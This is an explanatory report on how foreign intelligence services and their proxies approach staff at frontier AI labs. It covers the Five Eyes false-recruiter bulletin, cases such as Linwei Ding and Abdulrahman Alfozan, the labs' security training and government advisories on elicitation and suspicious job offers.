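# Security advisories for AI lab staff on unsolicited contact from foreign actors

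## What is an unsolicited foreign contact, and why are AI lab staff targets?

An unsolicited contact is an online or in-person approach that the recipient did not seek, from someone whose identity or purpose the recipient cannot confirm. It is a foreign contact when that person acts for a government, company or institution abroad. Most such approaches are genuine job offers, speaking invitations or interview requests. A few begin an intelligence service's attempt to obtain secrets, so governments have long briefed diplomats, soldiers and defence contractors on how to handle them.

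Staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now need the same knowledge. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the US House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In his testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith compared the labs with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its isolation in the New Mexico desert. AI researchers travel, change jobs, publish and work with outside contractors. Feith credits this openness with much of American innovation but also considers it a weakness.

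*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI labs face state threats that no company can counter alone. It draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs, and they disclose that interest.

### The basic terms

Suppose a consultant messages an engineer he has never met and offers her $400 for an hour's call about AI data centres. The contact is unsolicited because she did not seek it, and she does not know who is paying the consultant. The offer may be honest. If her former supervisor, now in Zurich, calls with the same questions, the call comes from abroad, but she knows who he is and roughly why he is asking.

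A foreign actor is a foreign government, its intelligence service, a proxy for either, or a foreign firm or institution acting for itself. A carmaker in Seoul that wants to hire a speech-recognition team is therefore a foreign actor. The term depends on whom someone acts for, not on their nationality. An American whom a foreign intelligence service pays to make introductions is a proxy for that service, while a colleague from China is not a foreign actor. Labs employ people from many countries, so a rule based on nationality would put much of the workforce under suspicion and fail to identify proxies like the American.

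Elicitation means drawing out sensitive information through conversation that seems ordinary. The SECURE Center (2025), which advises US universities on research security, lists flattery, subtle questioning, professional requests and appeals to a person's expertise among the techniques. For example, without asking a question, a stranger at a conference dinner might say that nobody trains models a certain way any more, then wait for an expert at the table to correct him. Researchers also often talk to each other this way simply because they enjoy the argument.

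A cover company is a real or invented firm that hides who is behind an approach. An example would be a "risk advisory" business with a website, an address in Singapore and no traceable employees. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, a bulletin on behalf of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters or consultants for such companies and say they are located outside China. Foreign intelligence services also work behind legitimate firms, according to the bulletin, so confirming that a company exists does not show who its client is.

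### What lab staff have that others want

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it and without the safeguards its developer put around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that actors "ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states" have reason to want them, but records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to announce it.

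Few employees could take the weights, but many hold credentials: passwords, access tokens and badges that open the systems around them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US policy research institute RAND, reports that the experts it consulted thought attacks using exposed credentials or social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) were feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. That class is defined as roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000.

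Staff also know the techniques that make AI systems cheaper or better, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". Some concern a model's design and training data, while others improve a model after its main training run or make a finished model run faster. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. On that trend, a competitor who acquired a year's worth of new methods could do with one chip what had previously taken nearly three. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said people were probably trying to steal them, perhaps successfully.

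An experienced researcher also remembers which promising ideas her team tried and abandoned, and a rival who learns this can skip months of expensive experiments. Participants in the RAND study raised the importance of knowing what does not work. A researcher can easily mention a failed idea over a drink because it does not feel like a secret.

Staff can also reveal a lab's plans, such as the size of the next training run, the date of a release, or a research direction that management has quietly dropped, as well as information about their colleagues. The US Department of the Interior tells its employees that intelligence officers use elicitation to learn "about you, your work, and your colleagues". In the Five Eyes bulletin, the Canadian government lists curiosity about a candidate's network as typical of a false job offer, since each contact may lead to another recruit. A junior employee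 with no access to anything sensitive may still know who administers the computing cluster and which senior scientist is unhappy, and both facts are useful to someone choosing whom to approach next.

### Why a conversation can leak a method but not a set of weights

The difference is mostly size. A person reading a model's trillion weights aloud at one per second would need more than 31,000 years. To steal weights, someone has to move a very large file off a computer, and a company can keep that file on a few servers, restrict access to them and monitor the traffic leaving them. The second of five security levels in an earlier RAND framework requires weights to be stored only on servers, never on laptops.

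Nobody can apply that condition to what a researcher remembers. Participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design most modern language models use, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party. A custom training pipeline is harder to pass on in conversation because it may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to carry away, so a company cannot assume that its best ideas are the hardest to leak.

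A conversation can still help someone steal model weights, though the weights themselves must be copied separately. It may reveal an administrator's name, the brand of a security product or, in a bad case, a password.

Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them at once, whereas a stolen method is worth little to an actor without chips, data and engineers, though such an actor might sell it to someone better equipped. For an actor with those resources, the method can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Learning it before publication would not have given a rival a model to deploy, but the rival could have used it to make each of its own language models markedly more usable. Advantages of this sort can last from weeks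 to years.

Labs used to publish many such methods, and the habit of sharing them remains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that labs now keep more of them private for commercial reasons, and that protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights. Researchers may not know which details their employer considers confidential, and their profession rewards explaining things well.

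This helps explain why the experts in the RAND study put human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people, at the top of their concerns. Twenty specialists took part, most of them from security; three had expertise in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. Their judgement is good evidence of what security professionals fear, but not of how often labs have actually lost secrets through conversations.

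### Who sends the message

Unsolicited contact may come from intelligence officers, who work for a state and conceal it, or from people who act for them, sometimes without knowing who the final client is. For example, a freelance recruiter might take a brief from what looks like a consultancy, search for suitable engineers and pass on their names in good faith. Her identity and references would be real, and she would answer every question truthfully as far as she knew.

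Foreign companies are another group, and they hire and buy on their own behalf. A rival lab in Paris or Shenzhen that offers a researcher twice her salary is competing normally, but it goes too far if it asks her to bring her employer's code. It can be hard for outsiders to tell company activity from state activity because, in Feith's account, Beijing acquires technology through investors, research partnerships, suppliers and customers as well as spies.

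The last group is scholars, investors and journalists who have no connection with any of this. A professor wants a speaker for her seminar, or an analyst at an investment fund pays for an hour of industry background. Reporters ask what is happening inside a company as part of their job, and the answer may be something the public ought to know. An employee who talks to the press about a safety problem may breach a contract, but the breach is not evidence that the reporter is a foreign agent.

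These senders' first messages look alike because they all find recipients through papers, conference talks and networking sites, and they all offer something agreeable to get a reply. Honest senders are often vague too: recruiters withhold a client's name until they have a candidate, and funds do not advertise what they are thinking of buying. An intelligence officer copies these habits because they are normal. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at US defence contractors. DCSA (2026), which announced the agency's latest report on threats to those firms, described foreign intelligence bodies exploiting routine hiring and expert consultations. The first message seldom asks for anything secret. Differences between the senders tend to appear later, in who pays, how far the questions go and whether the sender will explain either.

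The Canadian government advises people to demand more information from an employer they doubt, and to suspect a fake if the employer doesn't provide basic facts about the company. An honest recruiter can answer with very little effort. This check works against an invented firm, less well against a real firm with a hidden client, and hardly at all against a go-between who believes what she is telling the target.

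Stricter filters can flag many more innocent people than spies when few messages are hostile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's staff receive 1,000 unexpected messages in a year and that five come from an intelligence service. A rule of thumb that catches four of the five and wrongly flags one in ten of the others will flag about 100 innocent people, so roughly one flagged message in 26 will be hostile. If the lab treats every flagged sender as a spy, it will lose hires, collaborators and invitations, and the researchers who hear from abroad most often will lose the most.

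### From advice to criminal law

Governments and employers can influence how a person responds to such a message through measures ranging from advisories, which are published warnings that recommend conduct but have no legal force, to mandatory rules, which carry penalties for breach. The employee usually ends up filing a contact report, an account of the approach that goes to a security office.

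| Instrument | What it can compel | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Nothing | Reach people who never read it, or penalise those who ignore it |
| Employer briefing | Attendance, if the employer insists | Create a clear duty to report unless a contract or workplace policy backs it |
| Contract or grant condition | Confidentiality, contact reports or notice of travel, on pain of dismissal, a lawsuit or lost funding | Bind anyone who has not agreed to it |
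| Statutory duty | Reports or disclosures from everyone in a class that the law defines | Cover people outside the class, or make anyone recognise a disguised approach |
| Criminal prohibition | Restraint from acts such as espionage or theft of trade secrets, on pain of prison | Oblige the recipient of a message to mention it, unless a separate duty exists |

The Five Eyes bulletin is among the less binding advisories. The Government of Canada asks people who suspect an approach to contact their corporate security office, but doing so is not a legal requirement. The bulletin also notes that unauthorised disclosure of classified or sensitive information can lead to prosecution under espionage laws.

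Employer briefings are more specific, mainly because they name someone to call. In a bulletin on elicitation, Stony Brook University directs researchers to the head of their project, then to its research security programme, and then to its risk management office. This detail helps someone who has had an odd conversation and is not sure whether it is worth reporting.

Most private companies rely on contracts for legal protection. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the law firm Fenwick advises AI companies to define confidential information clearly in their agreements and to specify which obligations continue after employees leave. These agreements also support criminal trade secret cases, since a US company can claim a trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Employers can go much further. The RAND framework includes strict rules on foreign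 travel and a duty to report relationships at the fourth of its five security levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state services. The fifth level includes living quarters on site. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that such measures would improve security but hurt research and company culture. They disagreed about whether the added security was worth the harm.

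Laws usually impose duties on people or companies that have accepted a particular status, most often a security clearance, which is a government's approval for access to classified information. Much of the work at an AI lab involves no classified information. Similarly, under Feith's proposal for young technology companies, the government would start with voluntary help, including threat intelligence and a named official to call. It would impose stronger obligations only on companies that take on classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

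## How have AI lab staff been approached, and what have their employers told them?

The most detailed public account of an approach to someone at a frontier AI developer concerns an engineer in Google's AI division. Early in 2026, a woman started talking to him at a gym in New York. She said she came from a California town near the one where he grew up and that she loved climbing, as he did. He declined her dinner invitation. The next day he met her again near his hotel. The coincidences bothered him, so he told Google's security team, which later informed him that she was very probably a spy. The New York Times reported the story in an investigation based on court documents and more than 20 interviews. An Italian summary, Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, does not give the woman's country or employer.

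A stranger could have learned about the climbing and the home town from social media. Mark Trott, who spent more than a decade in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office and now works for a security company, says that spies study a target's online life. He says some also hire private investigators to learn the person's routine and then stage a chance meeting. His comments appear in World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, a Chinese-language summary of a San Francisco Standard article. The engineer's story is therefore plausible, but Google reached only a probable conclusion and has not explained how.

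Few of the other publicized cases began this way. Several involve employees who took secrets or allegedly tried to, and the most famous is an accusation that no court has tested.

| Case | Kind of case | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer at a New York gym | Unsolicited approach, which he reported | No reported charge |
| Malware emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Unsolicited approach online | No reported charge; OpenAI suspects a group based in China |
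| Linwei Ding, Google | Insider who took files | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged insider | He pleaded not guilty to a recording charge and awaits trial |
| Alice Huang and Nvidia's Jensen Huang | Disputed allegation about a relationship | US officials accuse her of intelligence links; Beijing denies it |
| Igor D'iu, Palo Alto | Alleged surveillance of a defence technology firm's staff | A grand jury indicted him |

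### Strangers at the door

The emails to OpenAI targeted staff whose job is to answer strangers. A group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter posed as ChatGPT users asking for customer support. The attachments carried malware that could take screenshots and copy data from the computer of anyone who opened them. OpenAI said the attempt failed, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees*.

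Other strangers apply for jobs at the labs. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies going public list many possible risks, so a warning about what might happen is weak evidence. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because Anthropic says it has already happened. But a false name doesn't show who sent an applicant, and some of these people may simply want the salary.

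Prosecutors say Russian handlers sent Igor D'iu to a coffee shop near the offices of a Palo Alto company that supplies Ukraine, told him to work out which customers were employees, and had him photograph their laptop screens. He also searched online for their home addresses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). The case involved no friendly approach. Constantin identifies the company as Palantir. Palantir makes data analysis software and does not train frontier models, but a lab employee in the same coffee shop would have been just as easy to photograph.

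### Employees who already had access

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology.

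The job offer Ding received does not seem to have started the theft. According to the indictment unsealed in March 2024, a Chinese technology startup offered him the post of chief technology officer within weeks after he first copied Google's files. He later founded his own company and pitched it on stage in Beijing in November 2023, at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, as The Wire China (2026) describes. Ding's crime was to build the business on technology he had stolen and then offer to help a foreign government develop the same technology. Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, told the court that it was not a crime to leave Google to start a business in China or to want China to succeed.

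An advisory about suspicious messages would probably have done little to stop Ding, and controls on copying files had a better chance. If the indictment's dates are right, he was already taking files when the job offer arrived, and it isn't unusual for a company to want to hire a Google engineer.

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is at a much earlier stage. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI's product team as an engineer in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras showed him near the room many times although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Someone using a chatbot account associated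 with his wife had asked how to build and hide such a recorder. OpenAI dismissed him and referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him in early October. Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or extracted model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors later said that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI during September, and that he uploaded some to Dropbox. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors also say he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia,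 according to a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. The recruitment attempt is the only part of the case that resembles an outside approach, but it may have been an ordinary job offer, and the article does not establish who contacted whom first.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. In November his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of either. They answered that the lawyer was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A magistrate judge who had refused to release him in October released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and a trial is expected in January,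 according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports.

### The allegation at Nvidia

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies this. Reuters could not reach her for comment.

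Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but President Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate him. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had met the woman he had an affair with in 2023, that the relationship ran from the second half of 2024 to early 2026, and that she asked Nvidia for a job only after it ended. He said he learned of her suspected intelligence links from the news, and that his lawyers had told him he did not need to disclose the relationship on his security clearance form. These details come from The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the hearing. Nvidia's board investigated and does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security, according to Ma.

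Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some reached China illegally. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Proof of smuggling would not show that the relationship was an intelligence operation. It is also unclear from public accounts who sought out whom in 2023, so the first meeting may not have been an unsolicited approach.

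### What the companies tell their staff

OpenAI was training staff to expect spies before it found the recorder. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes the sessions, citing people familiar with them. In one scenario, a spy keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and slips questions about work into the small talk. The Journal presents this as a training exercise, though some later coverage reads as if it had happened to someone.

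Company leaders also told staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. To illustrate seduction, trainers tell a story about a US diplomat in Russia, in which a foreign service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne. When he declined, it sent a redhead, and then a young man. The lesson is presumably that someone who refuses once may be approached again, which fits the experience of the Google engineer who met the same woman again a day after turning down dinner.

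Much of the advice is about what strangers can see. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy filters on their screens on public transport. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has recruited the cleaners or kitchen staff. Managers often repeat this advice, sometimes on Slack.

The Journal says only that Anthropic and Google gave "similar warnings". According to Key4biz, The New York Times reported that all three companies issued new recommendations in 2026, asking staff to be careful when talking to strangers at industry events and to avoid drinking alone in hotel bars. By this account, staff are most exposed in the gyms, restaurants and hotels around technology conferences.

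The advice fits some of the known cases better than others. The rules on logos and screens address the alleged surveillance in Palo Alto almost exactly. A logo rule helps less against someone who has already picked a target, since researchers put their names and employers on their papers. Offers of money have a precedent at Twitter. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, which prosecutors said had paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars for information on its critics' accounts. None of the precautions would have hindered Ding, who had legitimate access, and they don't cover a colleague with a recorder.

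The playground scenario is harder to use because parents ask each other what they do for a living and go back to the same playground every week. An employee who took the story literally would have to suspect most of the adults there. A more useful sign is someone who returns to the details of the work after the employee changes the subject, although a curious neighbour might do that too.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, gives a longer list of warning signs in Ma's article: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. His advice is for executives, who he thinks are hard to warn once they are emotionally involved, so he wants companies to give other people a way to step in when an executive won't listen.

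The press accounts describe these precautions in some detail, but not what an employee has to do after a strange encounter. Google's engineer knew whom to tell about his. The full advisories would specify whether staff at the three companies must report such encounters or merely may, how soon, and what the security team does next, but none of the three has published its advisory.

### How common are romantic approaches?

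One member of Google's security team told the New York Times that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to win a target's trust, had almost doubled over the past year, and that many of the attempts involved staff in the AI division. This is the only figure for any lab, and it is weak evidence. It comes from one person and includes no totals, so the rise could be from 6 cases to 11 or from 60 to 110. The cases are also only suspected. Google warned its staff about such approaches during 2026, and people who have just heard a warning tend to report things they would once have ignored, so the number could have risen even if there were no more spies than before.

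Evidence from outside the labs is no firmer. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* summarises an October 2025 article in The Times of London. It relies on James Mulvenon, an intelligence consultant who says that attractive young Chinese women send him large numbers of LinkedIn requests. It also quotes an unnamed former counterintelligence officer who says that spies marrying their targets is "so prevalent". Neither gives a count, and Mulvenon's firm advises clients on this kind of risk.

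Claims like these can harm employees when employers act on them. Key4biz reports that some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. Such a rule would deny employees career opportunities because of their sex and marital status, and it would not address approaches to married men. A warning that describes the spy as a young Chinese woman has the same faults as a rule based on nationality. According to the Journal, China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, and several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported rising concern in 2025 about xenophobia in the industry, where a large share of technical staff are of Asian descent.

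### Hiring from the intelligence services

The labs are also hiring counterintelligence staff. Anthropic has hired 33 in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to workforce data from Revelio Labs that Reuters compiled and Ma reports. OpenAI's number rose from nine to 22 in a year, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of the salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000. The Chinese business site Huxiu describes the same figures in words that could also mean advertised posts rather than hires, so the trend is more reliable than the exact totals.

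Some of the labs' senior appointees are former government officials. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times article by Patrick McGee and Rafe Rosner-Uddin.

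In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of up to $500,000, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). This person would run months-long investigations, gather evidence from access logs and interviews, and bring in the police where necessary. Anthropic is advertising for an engineer to track state-backed hacking groups. It has also recruited from the intelligence services for what the Financial Times calls "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own employees.

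This mixture of duties could discourage people from coming forward. A researcher who has an odd conversation at a conference may have to report it to someone who works beside the people who investigate staff. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. The three dispute the company's account, the Associated Press reported. The dismissals had nothing to do with foreign contacts, but colleagues may still hesitate to admit that they said too much to a stranger.

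### Earlier complaints about security at OpenAI

The damage from a successful approach depends on how much the target can see, and OpenAI staff could see a great deal. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had complained to senior leaders and the board about this, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those who complained concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about the problem.

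In 2023 the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4, then its newest model, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That tends to support Aschenbrenner's complaint, because it means every employee could see details of this kind. According to GZERO Media, OpenAI told its staff about the break-in but never announced it publicly.

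OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and does not store model weights in its shared repository. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. City AM described an earlier measure, "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project may discuss it. Tenting limits what any one employee can disclose, but it also frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

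Outside reviewers place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of the five levels in RAND's security framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

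### Why outsiders know so little

Former FBI officials told Dorfman and Cadell (*China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley*, 2026) that technology firms and the US government have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage because publicity might hurt business. The known cases are therefore likely to be a small and unusual sample, one that includes prosecutions but leaves out employees who ignored a message or politely declined a dinner.

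Secrecy also makes claims about spying hard to verify. Holden Triplett, a former FBI official who co-founded a security consultancy, estimates that more than 1,000 intelligence operatives are in Silicon Valley, according to World Journal. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies are already inside the big labs. They may be right, but neither figure comes with a method that others could check.

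No AI lab has published how many approaches its staff reported, or how many of those turned out to be innocent. DCSA can compile a total for US companies and universities with security clearances because they have to send it reports. It identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign actors to obtain sensitive information or technology from them in the 2025 fiscal year, about 7% more than the year before.

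## What do government warnings tell people to do?

The domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued *Safeguarding our secrets*, a bulletin on false recruiters, on 3 June 2026. It describes how, according to the agencies, Chinese military intelligence uses job advertisements to obtain secrets. Older advisories cover flattering messages, false profiles and odd consulting offers. Most of these are written for government employees, so AI researchers have to work out which parts apply to them.

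### A false job in five stages

Recruiters pose as employees of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise jobs for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork. They then rank the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive information. Recruiters used to message their targets directly but now increasingly wait for them to apply, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Someone who answers an advertisement has made the first contact, so advice about unsolicited offers may not seem to apply.

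The recruiter then interviews the applicant online, though he sometimes skips this step. He conceals his identity and may ask about the applicant's contacts in government. If she serves in the military, he may also ask about her role, her unit's activities and her home base or ship.

In the third stage, the recruiter asks the applicant for a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. She can often write it from public sources without breaking any rule. The report shows the recruiter what she knows and how willing she is to write for a client she cannot identify.

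The fourth stage is the first that should worry almost anyone. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for any further reports. At some point he also moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, which he describes as more secure. Many honest people prefer such apps, but the move also means that the job site, which could have closed his account, can no longer monitor the conversation.

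The agencies list payment last and describe it as a fee for each report. Recruits receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, and are offered more for more sensitive material. The money may arrive through PayPal, Wise, Western Union or cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

The Government of Canada says that a recruiter may invite the target to another country to meet "clients" who are intelligence officers. The recruiter may never reveal whom they work for, which lets the target plausibly deny knowing who it was. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) describes the same slow progression and says that people have often shared too much by the time they realise who is asking.

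### The evidence and China's denial

A week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 websites that appeared to belong to consulting firms and non-profit organisations. The Justice Department says conspirators had been building such sites since November 2023 and advertising jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork, Wellfound and other platforms. They gave recruits contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look legitimate, then pressed the recruits for "insider" information. The conspirators deny that any foreign government was involved.

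A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told The Record that the alleged Chinese espionage threat was "entirely fabricated" and called the accusation malicious slander. The spokesperson also described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network and accused its members of unscrupulous spying worldwide. China has answered earlier claims in similar words, according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

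The Five Eyes countries' own spying has no bearing on whether China places these advertisements. A better reason for caution is that the bulletin describes a pattern without setting out the cases behind it. The seizure affidavit gives more detail about the websites, job postings and payments, though it is still the government's account. Together, the two documents are fairly strong evidence that someone recruits people this way, but the public has to rely largely on the agencies' word that Chinese military intelligence is responsible.

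If a stranger offers an engineer money for her employer's unpublished methods, she should refuse whether the buyer is in Beijing or at a rival company nearby, so she does not need to settle that question first.

### What the other advisories ask for

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which leads the government's work against foreign spying, published a one-page bulletin in April 2025. NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* lists six red flags:

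- **Too good to be true:** remote or flexible work at a disproportionately high salary.
- **Flattery:** heavy praise, or talk of a "top candidate".
- **Scarcity:** a limited, one-off or exclusive opportunity for quick payment.
- **Urgency:** very fast replies and a rush to leave the networking site.
- **Expedited timelines:** hiring and payment within a few weeks rather than several months.
- **Requests:** harmless written reports at first, then demands for non-public information.

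Urgency and scarcity leave targets less time to check who is asking, and flattery makes them less inclined to check. Only the sixth flag concerns what the sender wants. Ordinary salespeople and recruiters routinely use the other five.

NCSC's bulletin advises employees to limit what they post about their work, especially any security clearance, to verify strangers by some other means before accepting an invitation to connect, and to research anyone who offers them a job. Serving officials should get permission in advance for all outside work, including small freelance jobs. Employers should train staff to recognise deceptive recruitment and make clear which information is sensitive, with no "gray areas". They should also plan departures carefully and offer mental health, financial and career support, since the bulletin is partly about people who have left government and need work.

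NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia*, from August 2025, applies more directly to AI researchers. It names artificial intelligence and machine learning among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts. Its warning signs include a professional contact who asks for information outside the scope of a contract, a request to leave official communication channels, and a casual acquaintance who knows or wants to know an unusual amount about someone's work. It advises researchers travelling to conferences to be clear about which areas they should and should not discuss.

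NCSC also describes a South Korean consulting firm that sought US semiconductor experts for unspecified clients at upwards of $300 an hour. The firm was a front for China's armed forces. Expert networks, which connect paying clients with specialists, carry a similar risk because their business model hides the final client. In the 2023 fiscal year, some of them offered employees of US defence contractors paid consultations on sensitive technology, and occasionally sent lists of questions. These networks were based in countries including China, Russia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, so a rule that flagged only senders from hostile countries would have missed many of them.

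Britain started its campaign in April 2021. *Think Before You Link* (CPNI, 2021) describes how security and behavioural science experts at the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government advisory body, designed it for launch across the Civil Service. The campaign tells people to recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager, and then remove the contact. Reporting first is sensible because someone who removes the profile first may lose messages that an investigator would want to read.

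The Security Institute's *SyI Quarterly 7* describes the campaign's warning signs in more detail, including a fee of thousands of pounds for a report or presentation, an invitation to write for a "prestigious" journal, and heavy use of words like "expert" and "talent". The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that now runs the campaign, supplies employers with posters, wallet cards and a timetable. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for senior staff, sets out a 12-week live campaign, after which employers look at their reporting statistics.

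The size of the problem in Britain is uncertain. techUK (2021) cited an MI5 estimate that malicious profiles had approached 10,000 government officials over five years. The University of Portsmouth (2022) reported more than 10,000 targets from across business and society in the previous year. Both could be right, but the same round number for different groups and periods is a poor basis for measuring a trend.

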